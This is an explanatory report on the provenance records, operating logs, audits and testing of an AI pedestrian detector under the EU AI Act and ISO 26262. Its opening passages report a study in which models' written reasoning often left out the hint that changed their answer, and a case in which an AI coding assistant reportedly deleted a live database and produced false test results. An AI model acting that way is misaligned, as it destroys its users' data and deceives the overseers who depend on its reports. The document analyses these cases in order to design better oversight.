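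A model's account of its own output is not much more reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint to the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are now old, and answering quiz questions differs from drafting requirements, but the result shows that a detailed explanation can omit what determined the answer. For R-17, the tool might explain "by day" as a deliberate limit on scope when it had written the phrase because the search returned only daytime trials.

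*Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) recounts a case at the software company Replit in which an AI coding assistant reportedly deleted a live database and produced false test results. The assistant's later output included a statement that it had "panicked", but recording panic as the cause would have given an investigator no useful information. The paper points to more ordinary causes, including an experimental tool's direct access to the live system and the lack of human approval for critical operations.

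They conclude that logs of prompts and responses are not enough, and would also record the model's internal reasoning where it can be explained. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave that reasoning out, arguing that it varies between models and versions, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that the model's supplier may forbid customers to log it. For requirements, leaving it out seems the better default, because the prompt, the sources and the raw output already record the model's input and output. If the company keeps the reasoning, it should store it as part of the output, not in the reason field.

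People misremember and tidy up their reasons too, so the company should ask for them when people decide, before the tool suggests any. One blunt sentence is enough. If Brandt adopts a reason the tool wrote, the trail should record that the tool wrote it and Brandt adopted it.

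## Keeping logs of the system in operation

The provenance trail for R-17 records what people decided about the detector. To find out how the detector behaves at a real crossing, the company needs an operating log. From 2 December 2027, Article 12 of the AI Act requires the detector to be able to keep one, but lets the provider decide nearly all of what it contains.

### What Article 12 requires

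In Osborne Clarke's marked-up Act, Article 12 requires a high-risk AI system to technically allow automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The log must be able to capture events relevant to three purposes:

- finding situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- the provider's monitoring after sale, under Article 72;
- monitoring by the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system, under Article 26(5).

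For the crossing detector, the deployer is the road operator.

The AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance by comparing them with a database. These systems must be able to record the start and end of each use, the database used, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The detector finds pedestrians without identifying them, so these requirements don't apply to it.

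The gap may not close soon. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, traced the question to the Commission's request for a logging standard. The request's 32 words on content only require the standards bodies to cover everything in Article 12. Authorities can ask for access to a provider's logs under Article 21(2), but Mahale points out that the provider has already decided how detailed those logs are.

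Readers also disagree about how much traceability Article 12 requires. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) reads it as requiring enough to reconstruct how the system functioned. Mahale finds only system-level duties, so a provider could comply without being able to identify which component caused a bad decision. The wording supports Mahale's reading, since it asks for traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". After an accident at a crossing, though, a log that can't distinguish a detector fault from a signal controller fault would be of little use.

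### Who keeps the log, and for how long

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The provider must keep the technical file for ten years.

The operator probably controls the log if the detector stores it in a roadside cabinet, while the company does if the detector sends it to the company's server. A maintenance contractor might hold the only copy, so the contracts should specify who keeps which logs. A company that arranges never to control any logs would have less to store but would struggle to monitor its product under Article 72.

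Six months is also rather short for this product. The company needs at least 13 months of records to compare the detector's performance this December with last December. An injured pedestrian might make a claim after the company has deleted the log but while it still has the file describing how the detector was supposed to work.

### A log for the crossing

Every entry needs a time, the crossing's number, an event code, and the versions of the software and settings. The other contents depend on the event:

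| Event | What to record with it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The detector reports a pedestrian | Time of the video frame, distance, confidence score | To check speed and range |
| The detector asks for a longer red | The request and the controller's response | To tell a detector fault from a controller fault |
| The image is too dark or blurred | Brightness, duration, whether the signal returned to fixed timing | To check that the safeguard works |
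| Someone presses the crossing button | Whether the detector reported anyone nearby | To find possible misses |
| Someone changes the software or settings | Old and new versions, who made the change | To find possible substantial modifications |
| An operator overrides the signal | Who did it and why | To help the operator monitor the system |
| A health check runs each minute | State of the camera, clock and memory | To tell an empty street from a dead camera |

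A single entry might read:

> 18 January 2028, 21:14:07.420; crossing 12; pedestrian reported; 31 m; confidence 0.71; frame taken at 21:14:07.260; software 4.2; settings 9

The entry doesn't need to repeat R-17, because the release record for software 4.2 lists the requirements that release was built to meet, including version 3 of R-17, and the tests it passed. An engineer can use the software version in the entry to find the exact requirement and its night test. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a tool for finding gaps in compliance with the Act, counts a log without version information as one such gap. It also treats fields such as an operator ID as mandatory, although Article 12 does not require them for a system like this.

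The two times in the entry are 160 ms apart, within the 300 ms that R-17 allows. An auditor couldn't confirm this from a log that rounded times to whole seconds. These times still don't show how long the person had been in view before the first detection.

The operator has to understand the entries too. Where relevant, Article 13(3)(f) requires the instructions to describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) warns that a log can formally meet the recording duty but fail to support human oversight. For example, a line reading "event 14, value 0.71" could meet the duty without helping a person oversee the system.

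### Storage and data protection

Suppose 2,000 pedestrians use the crossing each day and each generates five entries. With 1,440 health checks, that makes 11,440 entries a day. At 500 bytes each, they take up 5.7 MB. Video at 4 megabits per second takes up 43 GB a day, about 7,500 times as much.

| What the company keeps | Per day | Six months (183 days) | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event entries | 5.7 MB | 1.0 GB | 21 GB |
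| 30 random video clips of 20 seconds | 300 MB | 55 GB | 1.1 TB |
| Continuous video | 43 GB | 7.9 TB | 158 TB |

Ten years of entries would fit on a cheap memory stick, so storage costs are no reason to delete them after six months. Continuous video is expensive, especially for a company with hundreds of crossings, and it shows people's faces, companions and disabilities.

Article 2(7) leaves EU data protection law in force, and the articles on keeping logs list that law as a possible reason to depart from the six-month minimum. The Act does not specify which parts of a log must be deleted sooner. The company can avoid much of the conflict between the minimum and data protection law by keeping video out of the operating log and giving it a separate, shorter retention period. The remaining log entries may still need protection, because someone who crosses a quiet road at 5:40 every morning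 could be identifiable from the times alone.

The detector could overwrite its video after 48 hours, which needs about 86 GB of storage, and save clips only after an accident or for a random check, but an accident reported on the third day would have no video. The operator therefore needs a way to save the recording as soon as the police or a member of the public reports a collision.

Companies can easily apply the wrong retention period to logs. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) recommends deletion policies that comply with data protection law, but wrongly places the duty to keep logs in Article 18, which sets the ten-year period for documentation. A company that made the same mistake could store video of pedestrians for ten years.

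### Pedestrians the detector never saw

A pedestrian the system never detects does not appear in the log. Suppose 40 people cross the street between midnight and 4 a.m. and the detector misses them all. The log would contain 240 successful health checks and no pedestrians, just as it would if the street had been empty.

This means the log can't show whether the detector meets the 99% in R-17. It contains the number of pedestrians the detector found, but not how many were there. The company needs a second source for the actual number.

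The crossing button is the cheapest way to find people the detector may have missed. If someone presses it and the detector reports nobody nearby, the log can mark a possible miss. Some of these will be false alarms, because people sometimes press the button and walk away. The button also gives no information about people who cross without pressing it, who may need the detector most.

A radar or heat sensor can count people automatically. If a radar finds 1,000 pedestrians over a week of nights and the detector reports 960 of them, the detector's rate is about 96%, well below the rate R-17 requires. This estimate assumes that the two sensors miss people independently. If both tend to miss small children, those children appear in neither record and the true rate is lower.

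Staff can also watch video clips, but the clips must be chosen at random, because a system that saves a clip only when it detects someone will never save one in which it missed everybody. If each day's 30 random clips show 25 pedestrians, a month's clips will show 750, and a 1% miss rate would produce seven or eight misses. But if only 5% of people cross at night, fewer than 40 of the 750 will be night crossings. The company should therefore take extra clips at night and calculate the night miss rate separately.

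### The draft logging standards

Two standards on logging are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical basis, and the European prEN 18229-1 connects it to Article 12. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), prEN 18229-1 will contain the table needed for a presumption of conformity. In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 was in final draft and prEN 18229-1 was open for comment, until 20 August according to Mahale. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the ISO standard, less than six months before the duties begin.

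Under the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, providers choose which events to log according to risk. In the technical documentation, they must justify that choice, the precision of the timestamps and any limits due to privacy, and specify what happens when the memory is full. It would be useful for the company to settle these points now, even if the final wording changes.

Many of the triggers for a log entry are events the system can detect, such as software errors, unusual input or a suspected attack. As VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the draft, much of the required information describes errors and how the system handled them. If the system misses a pedestrian, however, it produces no error code. The draft does allow observers outside the system, human or automated, to supply log information, so a radar or a person watching clips would qualify.

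The May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate clauses on events for hazardous situations, substantial modifications, monitoring after sale and monitoring by deployers. Another clause covers reassessing which events to log. Reassessment makes sense because, as the ISO draft states, developers can't fully know what is important to record until the system is running.

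### Logging in practice

There is little evidence on how companies carry out Article 12. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, held a 90-minute workshop with eight staff at an AI start-up. The team already wanted better records for investigating customers' complaints, so it set up one open-source monitoring tool for both this and Article 12. Developers rated the value of the technical documentation beyond compliance as "negligible".

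This was one small company whose products were not high-risk, and Jarvers was its AI governance officer. Still, it seems plausible that engineers will be more willing to keep a log if it helps them fix faults. But they may record only what helps with debugging. A complaint about a crash leads them to a log entry, but a pedestrian the system failed to detect may never complain if they crossed safely.

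Rules for automated vehicles can be more specific. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a record of when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre. These entries help establish whether the person or the car was driving, but not whether the sensors detected a pedestrian. The new UN regulation on automated driving also has data recording specifications, which its drafters amended shortly before adoption, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

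### Monitoring after sale and reporting accidents

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check that the system still complies with the Act. The company could compare detections with button presses and radar counts every month, and review the random clips for night-time misses. The Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. Before the July amendment, it was supposed to adopt binding rules on the plan's contents by February 2026.

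Under Article 26(5), an operator that has reason to think the detector presents a risk must inform the company and the authorities and suspend use. At a crossing with a suitable backup, the operator could suspend use by returning the signal to fixed timing.

A serious incident also requires a report from the provider under Article 73. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link to the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, a suspected link is enough. The latest dates are:

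| Incident | Latest report after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, unless part of a widespread infringement (2 days) | 15 days |

The reporting period can start before the company knows about the incident. If the operator learns of a death on 1 March and tells the company on 8 March, the company may have only until 11 March to report it. The company can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

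After reporting an incident, the company must investigate it. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the detector in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An automatic software update the next night could make such a change, so the company should be able to block updates at a single crossing and copy its log, settings and video before anything overwrites them.

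Mahale argues that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, so providers already have to investigate serious incidents even though they have had no duty to keep a log. That reading is open to doubt because, as Mahale also notes, the postponement covers Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains the rules that make a system high-risk. A company with a detector already in use would be wise to keep logs either way.

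### When a finding reopens a requirement

Suppose the log for crossing 12 shows 40 button presses a week for which the detector reported no pedestrian. Staff check the clips and find people waiting 3 m from the camera. R-17 only covers distances from 5 m, so the detector could miss all of them and still meet the requirement.

Jansen, the engineer responsible for R-17, should then propose version 4 with a shorter minimum distance and link it to the finding. The hazard analysis, the tests and the safety manager's approval all need to be reviewed again, and so does every other crossing where the camera is mounted the same way. Jansen should also copy the relevant log entries into the provenance trail. Otherwise the recorded reason for version 4 could refer to a log that the company deleted after six months.

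If the clips had instead shown the detector missing 4% of pedestrians at 20 m, R-17 could stay as it is, but the company would have to fix the detector. Article 20 requires the company to take corrective action immediately if it has reason to believe that the detector no longer complies with the Act. That action may include disabling or recalling the detector.

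## Auditing the records

The AI Act doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the crossing detector's records before sale. The detector falls under point 2 of Annex III. Under Article 43(2), in Osborne Clarke's marked-up Act, providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of that annex assess their own compliance by following Annex VI.

### The company's own assessment

Under Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical file to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and verifies that the development process and the monitoring after sale match the file. The last step is especially useful when a drafting tool wrote the file. The provider might find, for example, that the file wrongly describes two reviewers for every requirement when the provenance trail shows one.

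The annex doesn't require a separate reviewer or a written report. Brandt, who approved R-17, could therefore do the whole assessment and overlook the 40 m again. The company should still have someone else do the assessment and keep a written report.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Retraining the detector to reach 50 m could well count as one. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned at the first assessment and described under point 2(f) of Annex IV don't count.

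The Commission can extend outside assessment to points 2 to 8, but it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Capacity is a fair concern because long queues for assessment would also delay safer products. Until the Commission acts, an accident investigator may be the first outsider to read the crossing detector's file.

### When a notified body is involved

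A notified body, an independent organisation designated to assess conformity, can have a role in two groups of systems, one of which is the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III. Providers of these systems can choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Most of those standards don't exist yet, so for now these providers would need a notified body. The crossing detector's provider may self-assess even without those standards.

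Products in Section A of Annex I to the AI Act, such as lifts, follow the assessment procedure in their own product law. If that procedure involves a notified body, the body also checks the Act's AI requirements. Notified bodies under those product laws must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

Under Annex VII, a notified body can read the file and, where its task requires this, get full access to the training and test data. It can also ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself, as appropriate. When everything else has proved insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for the trained model and its parameters. In a full Annex VII assessment, it then audits the quality management system periodically and may test the product again.

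The provider chooses the notified body and may be tempted to look for a lenient one. The Act limits this by requiring the provider to declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body.

### What the authorities can demand

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on the market, can also examine the crossing detector. Article 74(12) gives them full access to its documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as their work requires. They can get the source code on a reasoned request, but only if they need it to assess conformity and audits and tests based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

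Source code would be of limited use because the detector's behaviour depends mostly on values set during training. Article 74 doesn't mention those values, although Annex VII does. An authority might be able to get them through its general powers under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's market surveillance law. It is also unclear whether "the documentation" includes rejected drafts of R-17.

A body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body, can ask for the file if it suspects the detector misses wheelchair users. If the file isn't enough to tell, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test under Article 77(3).

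### Independence under ISO 26262

Part 2 of ISO 26262 calls its independent checks confirmation measures. A confirmation review examines one important work product, such as the hazard analysis. A functional safety audit examines whether the team followed the required processes. A functional safety assessment evaluates whether the item meets the standard's definition of functional safety.

The standard grades the independence of the person doing the check:

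- **I0:** the check is recommended, and anyone who does it must not be the author.
- **I1:** the check is required, and someone other than the author must do it.
- **I2:** the checker must also come from outside the team and have a different direct superior.
- **I3:** the checker must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

The audit and the assessment need I0 at ASIL B, I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D. R-17 is ASIL B, but the braking function also has an ASIL D goal on ghost braking, so the function's audit and assessment need I3. The review of the hazard analysis needs I3 at every ASIL, which makes sense because the ASIL comes from that analysis.

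| Check | Who does it | Independence required | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex VI, for the crossing | The provider | None | Before sale |
| Annex VII | A notified body | A separate organisation, chosen by the provider | Before sale, then periodically |
| Market surveillance | A national authority | A public body | Usually after sale |
| ISO 26262 audit and assessment, ASIL D | A colleague or an outsider | I3 | During development, before release for production |

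The detector in the car therefore gets a more independent check before sale than the one at the crossing, even though the AI Act requires a technical file only for the crossing. Under I3, however, the checker may still work for the same company and share its interest in meeting the launch date.

### An audit of an AI-assisted file

The following procedure would suit a colleague doing the Annex VI assessment, an ISO 26262 auditor or an outside expert. Whoever does the audit should choose which records to examine, because the company could otherwise pick its best ones.

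**The auditor follows the links in both directions.** The auditor picks a hazard, such as H-2, and opens every item linked to it, down to the raw results of the night test. The auditor then picks a test report at random and traces it back up to a hazard. Finally, the auditor reads the software version from the detector at crossing 12 and asks for the file that describes that version. If the company can only produce the file for a newer version, it can't show what it installed.

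**The auditor should compare the accepted text with the raw draft and its sources.** Ordinary software can mark the differences. For R-17, it would show that the engineer added "and night". The auditor should also look for conditions that appear in a source but in neither the draft nor the accepted text, because the reviewer missed those. An unusually low correction rate is another reason to ask questions. If the tool gets about 5% of its requirements wrong, 500 drafts should contain about 25 errors, so a reviewer who corrected none probably didn't read the drafts closely.

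**Approval times and reasons can reveal bulk acceptance.** If the trail shows that Brandt approved 90 requirements between 16:10 and 16:25 on a Friday, each took an average of ten seconds, which is enough time to read R-17 but not to open T-9 and compare the distances. An intact hash chain would only confirm that nobody altered those times later. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a long review meeting that morning with the approvals entered afterwards, which minutes or a marked-up copy would support. Other signs of bulk acceptance are the same reason pasted under dozens of requirements and an approval dated after the test that the requirement was supposed to guide.

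The auditor opens each cited source to check that it exists, that the company used the cited version, and that it supports the statement. The last check takes the most time and finds the subtler errors.

**The auditor can ask the approver to explain a decision.** Before showing Brandt the record, the auditor asks why version 2 of R-17 stops at 40 m. The answer "It matched T-9" agrees with the trail. If Brandt gives a different reason, the auditor should find out whether the record or Brandt's memory is wrong. It also helps to ask what would have led Brandt to reject the requirement. These questions work best for recent decisions because people forget, and failing to remember a decision from two years ago proves little.

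### How many records to check

The auditor can't do all this for 1,000 requirements, so they check a random sample of records. If a share *p* of the records is bad, each record picked is good with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* records in the sample are good with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one bad record is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of bad records | Records to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
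|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At 15 minutes per record, 59 records take about 15 hours and 299 take about 75 hours. The formula assumes a very large file. In a file of 1,000 records with ten bad ones, checking 258 would be enough, because the auditor never draws the same record twice.

The formula also holds only if the auditor recognises every bad record. If 5% of records are bad, an auditor who recognises 80% of the bad ones has only a 91% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 59, and would need to sample 74 for a 95% chance.

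A clean sample of 59 is therefore reasonable evidence that fewer than 5% of the records are bad. But 5% of 1,000 requirements is 50, so dozens could still be bad. If the auditor finds a bad record, correcting it isn't enough, because other requirements may have an error from the same cause.

Random sampling works well for errors scattered through the file, such as wrong clause numbers. It also works for errors concentrated in one chapter if the auditor draws individual requirements from the whole file. An auditor who instead reads three whole chapters out of 20 has a 15% chance of picking the bad one.

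Random sampling is a poor way to find a single critical error. If one of 1,000 requirements has a critical error, a sample of 59 has a 5.9% chance of including it, and a sample of 299 has a 29.9% chance. For a 95% chance, the auditor must read 950. If a critical requirement is missing, such as the limit on false alarms, the auditor won't find it even by reading all 1,000.

The auditor should therefore read every requirement that has a high ASIL or addresses a severe hazard, and a random sample of the rest. To find omissions, the auditor can list what the file should contain before reading it, as engineers can do with hazards. Published requirements for similar products, such as SMIRK's, are an easy source for this list.

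### Language models as reviewers

An auditor with 15 hours to check 1,000 requirements may want a language model to read those they don't have time for. Two studies of safety arguments give some idea of how well this might work, but the models they used are now old.

In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases. One case covered a pump that gives patients painkillers. The models wrote 960 reviews, using three kinds of prompt, four review criteria and five runs of each combination. There was no answer key, so one co-author rated every review from 1 (best) to 5.

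DeepSeek-R1, prompted with step-by-step instructions and a worked example, produced the best results, averaging 1.95 overall but about 2.7 for usefulness. The models were better at describing problems in detail than at getting them right. In one review, Gemini reported that two claims about the pump lacked evidence, but one of them was supported.

All four models also missed some claims explicitly marked as unfinished in the cases. This suggests they may also miss omissions, such as a missing limit on false alarms, which nobody marks.

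The models also graded the cases, but their grades hardly agreed. Agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A good grade from one model is therefore weak evidence that the file is good. The models' written comments are more useful because a person can check each one.

A model can also generate objections to a safety argument, which engineers then answer. This saves time only if someone separates good objections from vague ones. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) tried to automate that step in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*. They used 172 objections that GPT-4 had generated in a 2024 study, 75 to the safety case for an adaptive cruise control and 97 to one for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. Two human reviewers had graded whether each objection clearly explained what was wrong, where and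 why, but their agreement was low, at most 0.442 on a similar scale.

The automatic grader, built on the small language model BERT, reached an average F1 of about 0.84, where 1 is perfect. The preferred version scored only 0.43 to 0.69 against either reviewer alone, so the 0.84 appears to count a match with either one. The test sets were small, at 42 and 50 objections, and consisted mostly of cases where the reviewers disagreed. The grader also gave nearly every objection the top grade. For the collider, it gave the top grade for "why" to 46 of 50 objections, while the reviewers gave it to 29 and 34. An engineer who used this grader as a filter would still have to read almost all the objections.

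### When related models write and check

The company might use one model to draft R-17 and another to review it. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models and found that their mistakes overlap a good deal (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. If the reviewing model shares the drafting model's mistake, it will mark it as correct.

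Models from the same company shared more errors, so using a different supplier should help a little. It is not a full solution, because more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap between language models and another kind of AI judge, and the overlap persisted with each supplier's higher-tier models.

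A model may also score its own writing too highly. This is hard to measure, because a high score could mean that the text is good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compared models' scores for their own answers with reference judgements, and still found some self-preference. The company could have experts grade 50 requirements, some from the drafting tool and some from engineers, and check whether the reviewing model's scores exceed the experts' by more for the tool's requirements than for the engineers'.

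None of these experiments used safety requirements, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. But as with two human reviewers, the second check helps most if it misses different errors from the first. A model that is given the hazard analysis and the camera trials as well as the draft is more likely to detect that "and night" is missing.

### Fines, and invented statements

Under Article 99 of the Act, a provider that breaches its main duties, including the duty to have a proper technical file, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a request from an authority or notified body can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

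The limit on these fines is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for SMEs. In the July 2026 regulation, the European Union gave small mid-caps the lower limit for these fines too.

| Company | Breach of the provider's duties | Wrong information |
|---|---|---|
| SME, €40 million turnover | €1.2 million | €400,000 |
| Small mid-cap, €120 million | €3.6 million | €1.2 million |
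| Large company, €200 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| Large company, €2 billion | €60 million | €20 million |

These are maximums. Member states set the detailed rules, and the authority must consider the circumstances, including whether the provider acted intentionally or negligently, whether it cooperated and whether it reported the problem itself.

Article 99(5) makes no exception for text that a language model wrote. Suppose the drafting tool added to the file that "testers confirmed performance in rain and fog", but nobody ran those tests. If an authority asks for the file and the company sends it, the company has supplied incorrect information, even if everyone at the company believed the sentence. The lack of intent may reduce the fine, but signing off the claim without checking the test records looks a lot like negligence.

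The fine for supplying wrong information applies only to replies to a request, so a wrong sentence in a file that stays on the company's server doesn't trigger it. The sentence could still contribute to a breach of Article 11, which carries a higher maximum fine, if the rest of the file doesn't demonstrate compliance.

An answer can also mislead by being incomplete, even if every page is accurate. This happens if the authority asks for all night tests and the company sends only the one that the detector passed. If the authority asks for the drafts of R-17 and the company has deleted some under its retention schedule, the company should disclose the deletion instead of presenting the remaining drafts as the full set.

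Before replying to a request, the company should check every factual statement in the documents against its source, starting with test results and cited standards. An employee who finds an invented statement after the reply has gone out should get it corrected in writing at once, because the authority must take into account how it learned of the infringement. Article 99 doesn't cover the records for the detector in the car. A false statement in those records would be a matter for vehicle approval law, product liability or the contract with the car maker.

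## Testing whether the system behaves as the file says

Suppose an auditor has followed every link from R-17, up to hazard H-2 and down to the daytime test (V-31) and the night test (V-32), and found nothing wrong. Testers ran both tests on the software the company sells and signed a single report. The detector missed 18 of 2,000 test cases, so it found 99.1% of the pedestrians and met the 99% required by R-17.

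The same results look different when someone sorts them by time of day:

| | Test cases | Missed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day (V-31) | 1,920 | 6 | 99.7% |
| Night (V-32) | 80 | 12 | 85% |
| Together | 2,000 | 18 | 99.1% |

At a crossing that 100 people use each night, this detector would miss about 15. Bad luck doesn't explain this result, because a detector that found 99% of pedestrians at night would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of missing 12 or more in 80 independent cases.

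Every trace link in this file is correct. V-32 tests R-17 at night, and the signature is genuine. The problem is the wording of R-17, which requires 99% "of cases, by day and night". An engineer can reasonably read that as a single figure for day and night combined. The links show that a night test exists, but not how the detector performed in it or how little it counted towards the total.

R-17 allows 20 misses in 2,000 cases. If the testers had included only 20 night cases, the detector could have missed all of them and still passed, provided it missed none by day. The overall detection rate also depends on the season. If 30% of people cross after dark in December, the same detector finds about 95% of all people crossing that month.

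Jansen, the engineer responsible for R-17, could fix the requirement like this:

> The detector shall report a pedestrian at 5 to 50 m within 300 ms in at least 99% of daytime crossings and at least 99% of nighttime crossings, counted separately.

The results above clearly fail under this wording. V-32 also needs far more than 80 cases. Only changing the test to 1,000 cases by day and 1,000 at night would also have exposed the problem, because the detector would have found only about 92% overall. But someone could later change the mix back, so putting the separate figures in the requirement is safer.

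### Five gaps between the file and the street

Too few night cases is only one way for a well-documented detector to be unsafe.

| Gap | Example | Evidence that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement is wrong or missing | Nothing limits false alarms | Tests against the hazard itself, planned by people who haven't read R-17 |
| The test doesn't represent real use | 80 night cases out of 2,000 | A count of conditions at real crossings, and enough test cases in each important one |
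| The measure doesn't track harm | A missed person on the pavement counts as much as one in front of a car | Results scored by what the signal did and who was in danger |
| The system changed after the test | The company tested software 4.2 and installed 4.3 | The same tests on the installed version |
| Operators use the system outside its stated conditions | The camera is twice as high as in the tests | Records of each site, and new tests where a site differs |

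More testing against R-17 wouldn't reveal the missing limit on false alarms, because all 2,000 cases contain a pedestrian. To find false alarms, the testers need hours of video of empty streets, and they will collect it only if somebody has thought of the problem.

The measure can fail even when the detector works. A test that ends when the detector reports a pedestrian can't show that the signal controller received the report and kept the cars stopped. So the company also has to test the detector and controller together, at a real crossing or a copy of one.

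An auditor can find the fourth gap by comparing version numbers in the records, but needs a new test to find out whether the change did any harm. The fifth gap is harder to find because the company may not know how an operator has installed the camera. The company could put a warning in the instructions, but this helps only if the installer reads it. It could also keep the software from starting until someone has confirmed the camera's height.

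### How many crossings a claim needs

Suppose the detector misses a share *p* of pedestrians. The chance that it misses nobody in *n* independent crossings is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula that gives the size of an audit sample. To find the highest miss rate that still fits a perfect test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *pn* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the system has no misses in *n* crossings, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 3/*n*.

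After 3,000 crossings without a miss, the company can claim a miss rate below 0.1%, but not that the detector never misses anyone. At a crossing with 2,000 pedestrians a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean two misses a day.

The night test with 80 cases could not have supported the 99% in R-17. Even with no misses, the true miss rate could have been as high as 3.7%. The company needs about 300 night crossings without a miss to support 99%, and a detector that barely meets the requirement would pass such a test about one time in 20. A much better detector, with a miss rate of 0.1%, would pass 74% of the time. The company can reduce the risk of failing a good detector by planning a larger test that allows a few misses.

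The report also doesn't firmly establish 99% for day and night combined. With 18 misses in 2,000 cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 1.3% at the same level of confidence.

All of these figures assume independent crossings. If 30 volunteers each cross 100 times on one evening, the testers have 3,000 crossings but only 30 people, 30 sets of clothes and one kind of weather. If the detector misses people in a certain dark coat and no volunteer wears one, the test won't reveal the problem. In the worst case, the 3,000 crossings provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones, and a perfect score supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 10%.

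Getting separate results for every condition also takes a lot of testing. Two kinds of lighting, three kinds of weather and four groups of pedestrians make 24 combinations. At 300 crossings each, that is 7,200 crossings. The company will have to choose the combinations that matter most and explain the choice in its file.

Ordinary testing can't show that a failure is extremely rare. Suppose the car maker wants to show that ghost braking happens less than once in 100 million hours, the same rate as the ASIL D target for random hardware failures. That takes 300 million hours of driving without a single case, which would take a hundred test cars driving day and night more than 340 years. One case would raise the total to about 474 million hours, and a major software update could mean starting again.

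### Simulation and data from real use

Simulation can cover far more hours than test cars can, but the 3/*n* bound then applies only to the simulated world. If the simulator draws headlights without glare, a billion simulated hours will not show that glare hides pedestrians from the camera.

The company can check a simulator by comparing its predictions with real results. Suppose the simulator predicts three misses in 300 night crossings on a test track, and the detector then misses 12. The simulator overestimates how well the detector works at night, and its other results for night driving are doubtful until engineers find out why. The company should record the prediction before the track test, because otherwise someone could adjust the simulator to match the result. A good match at night doesn't show that the simulator is accurate in fog.

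Simulation is better for finding failures than for proving that they are rare. If a pedestrian behind a wet bus shelter goes undetected in the simulator, testers can build the same scene on a track and check whether the real detector also misses the pedestrian.

Data from real use is plentiful and has the right mixture of people, weather and light. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would reach 300 million hours in nine months. Cars can record each time they brake hard, so ghost braking is relatively easy to count. Missed pedestrians are harder to count because they leave no entry in the operating log. Suppose the company monitors 500 crossings, each used by 2,000 pedestrians a day, and wants to show a miss rate below one in ten million. It would have data on 30 million pedestrians within a month, but checking that many on random video clips would take staff more than six years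 at 25 pedestrians per crossing per day.

In-service figures are credible only if the reader knows how many crossings there were, how the company looked for misses, and which software version was running. A lack of complaints is very weak evidence. In-service testing also raises an ethical problem because the people using the crossing are the test subjects. The company should start with a few sites that have a safe backup, such as a long fixed crossing time.

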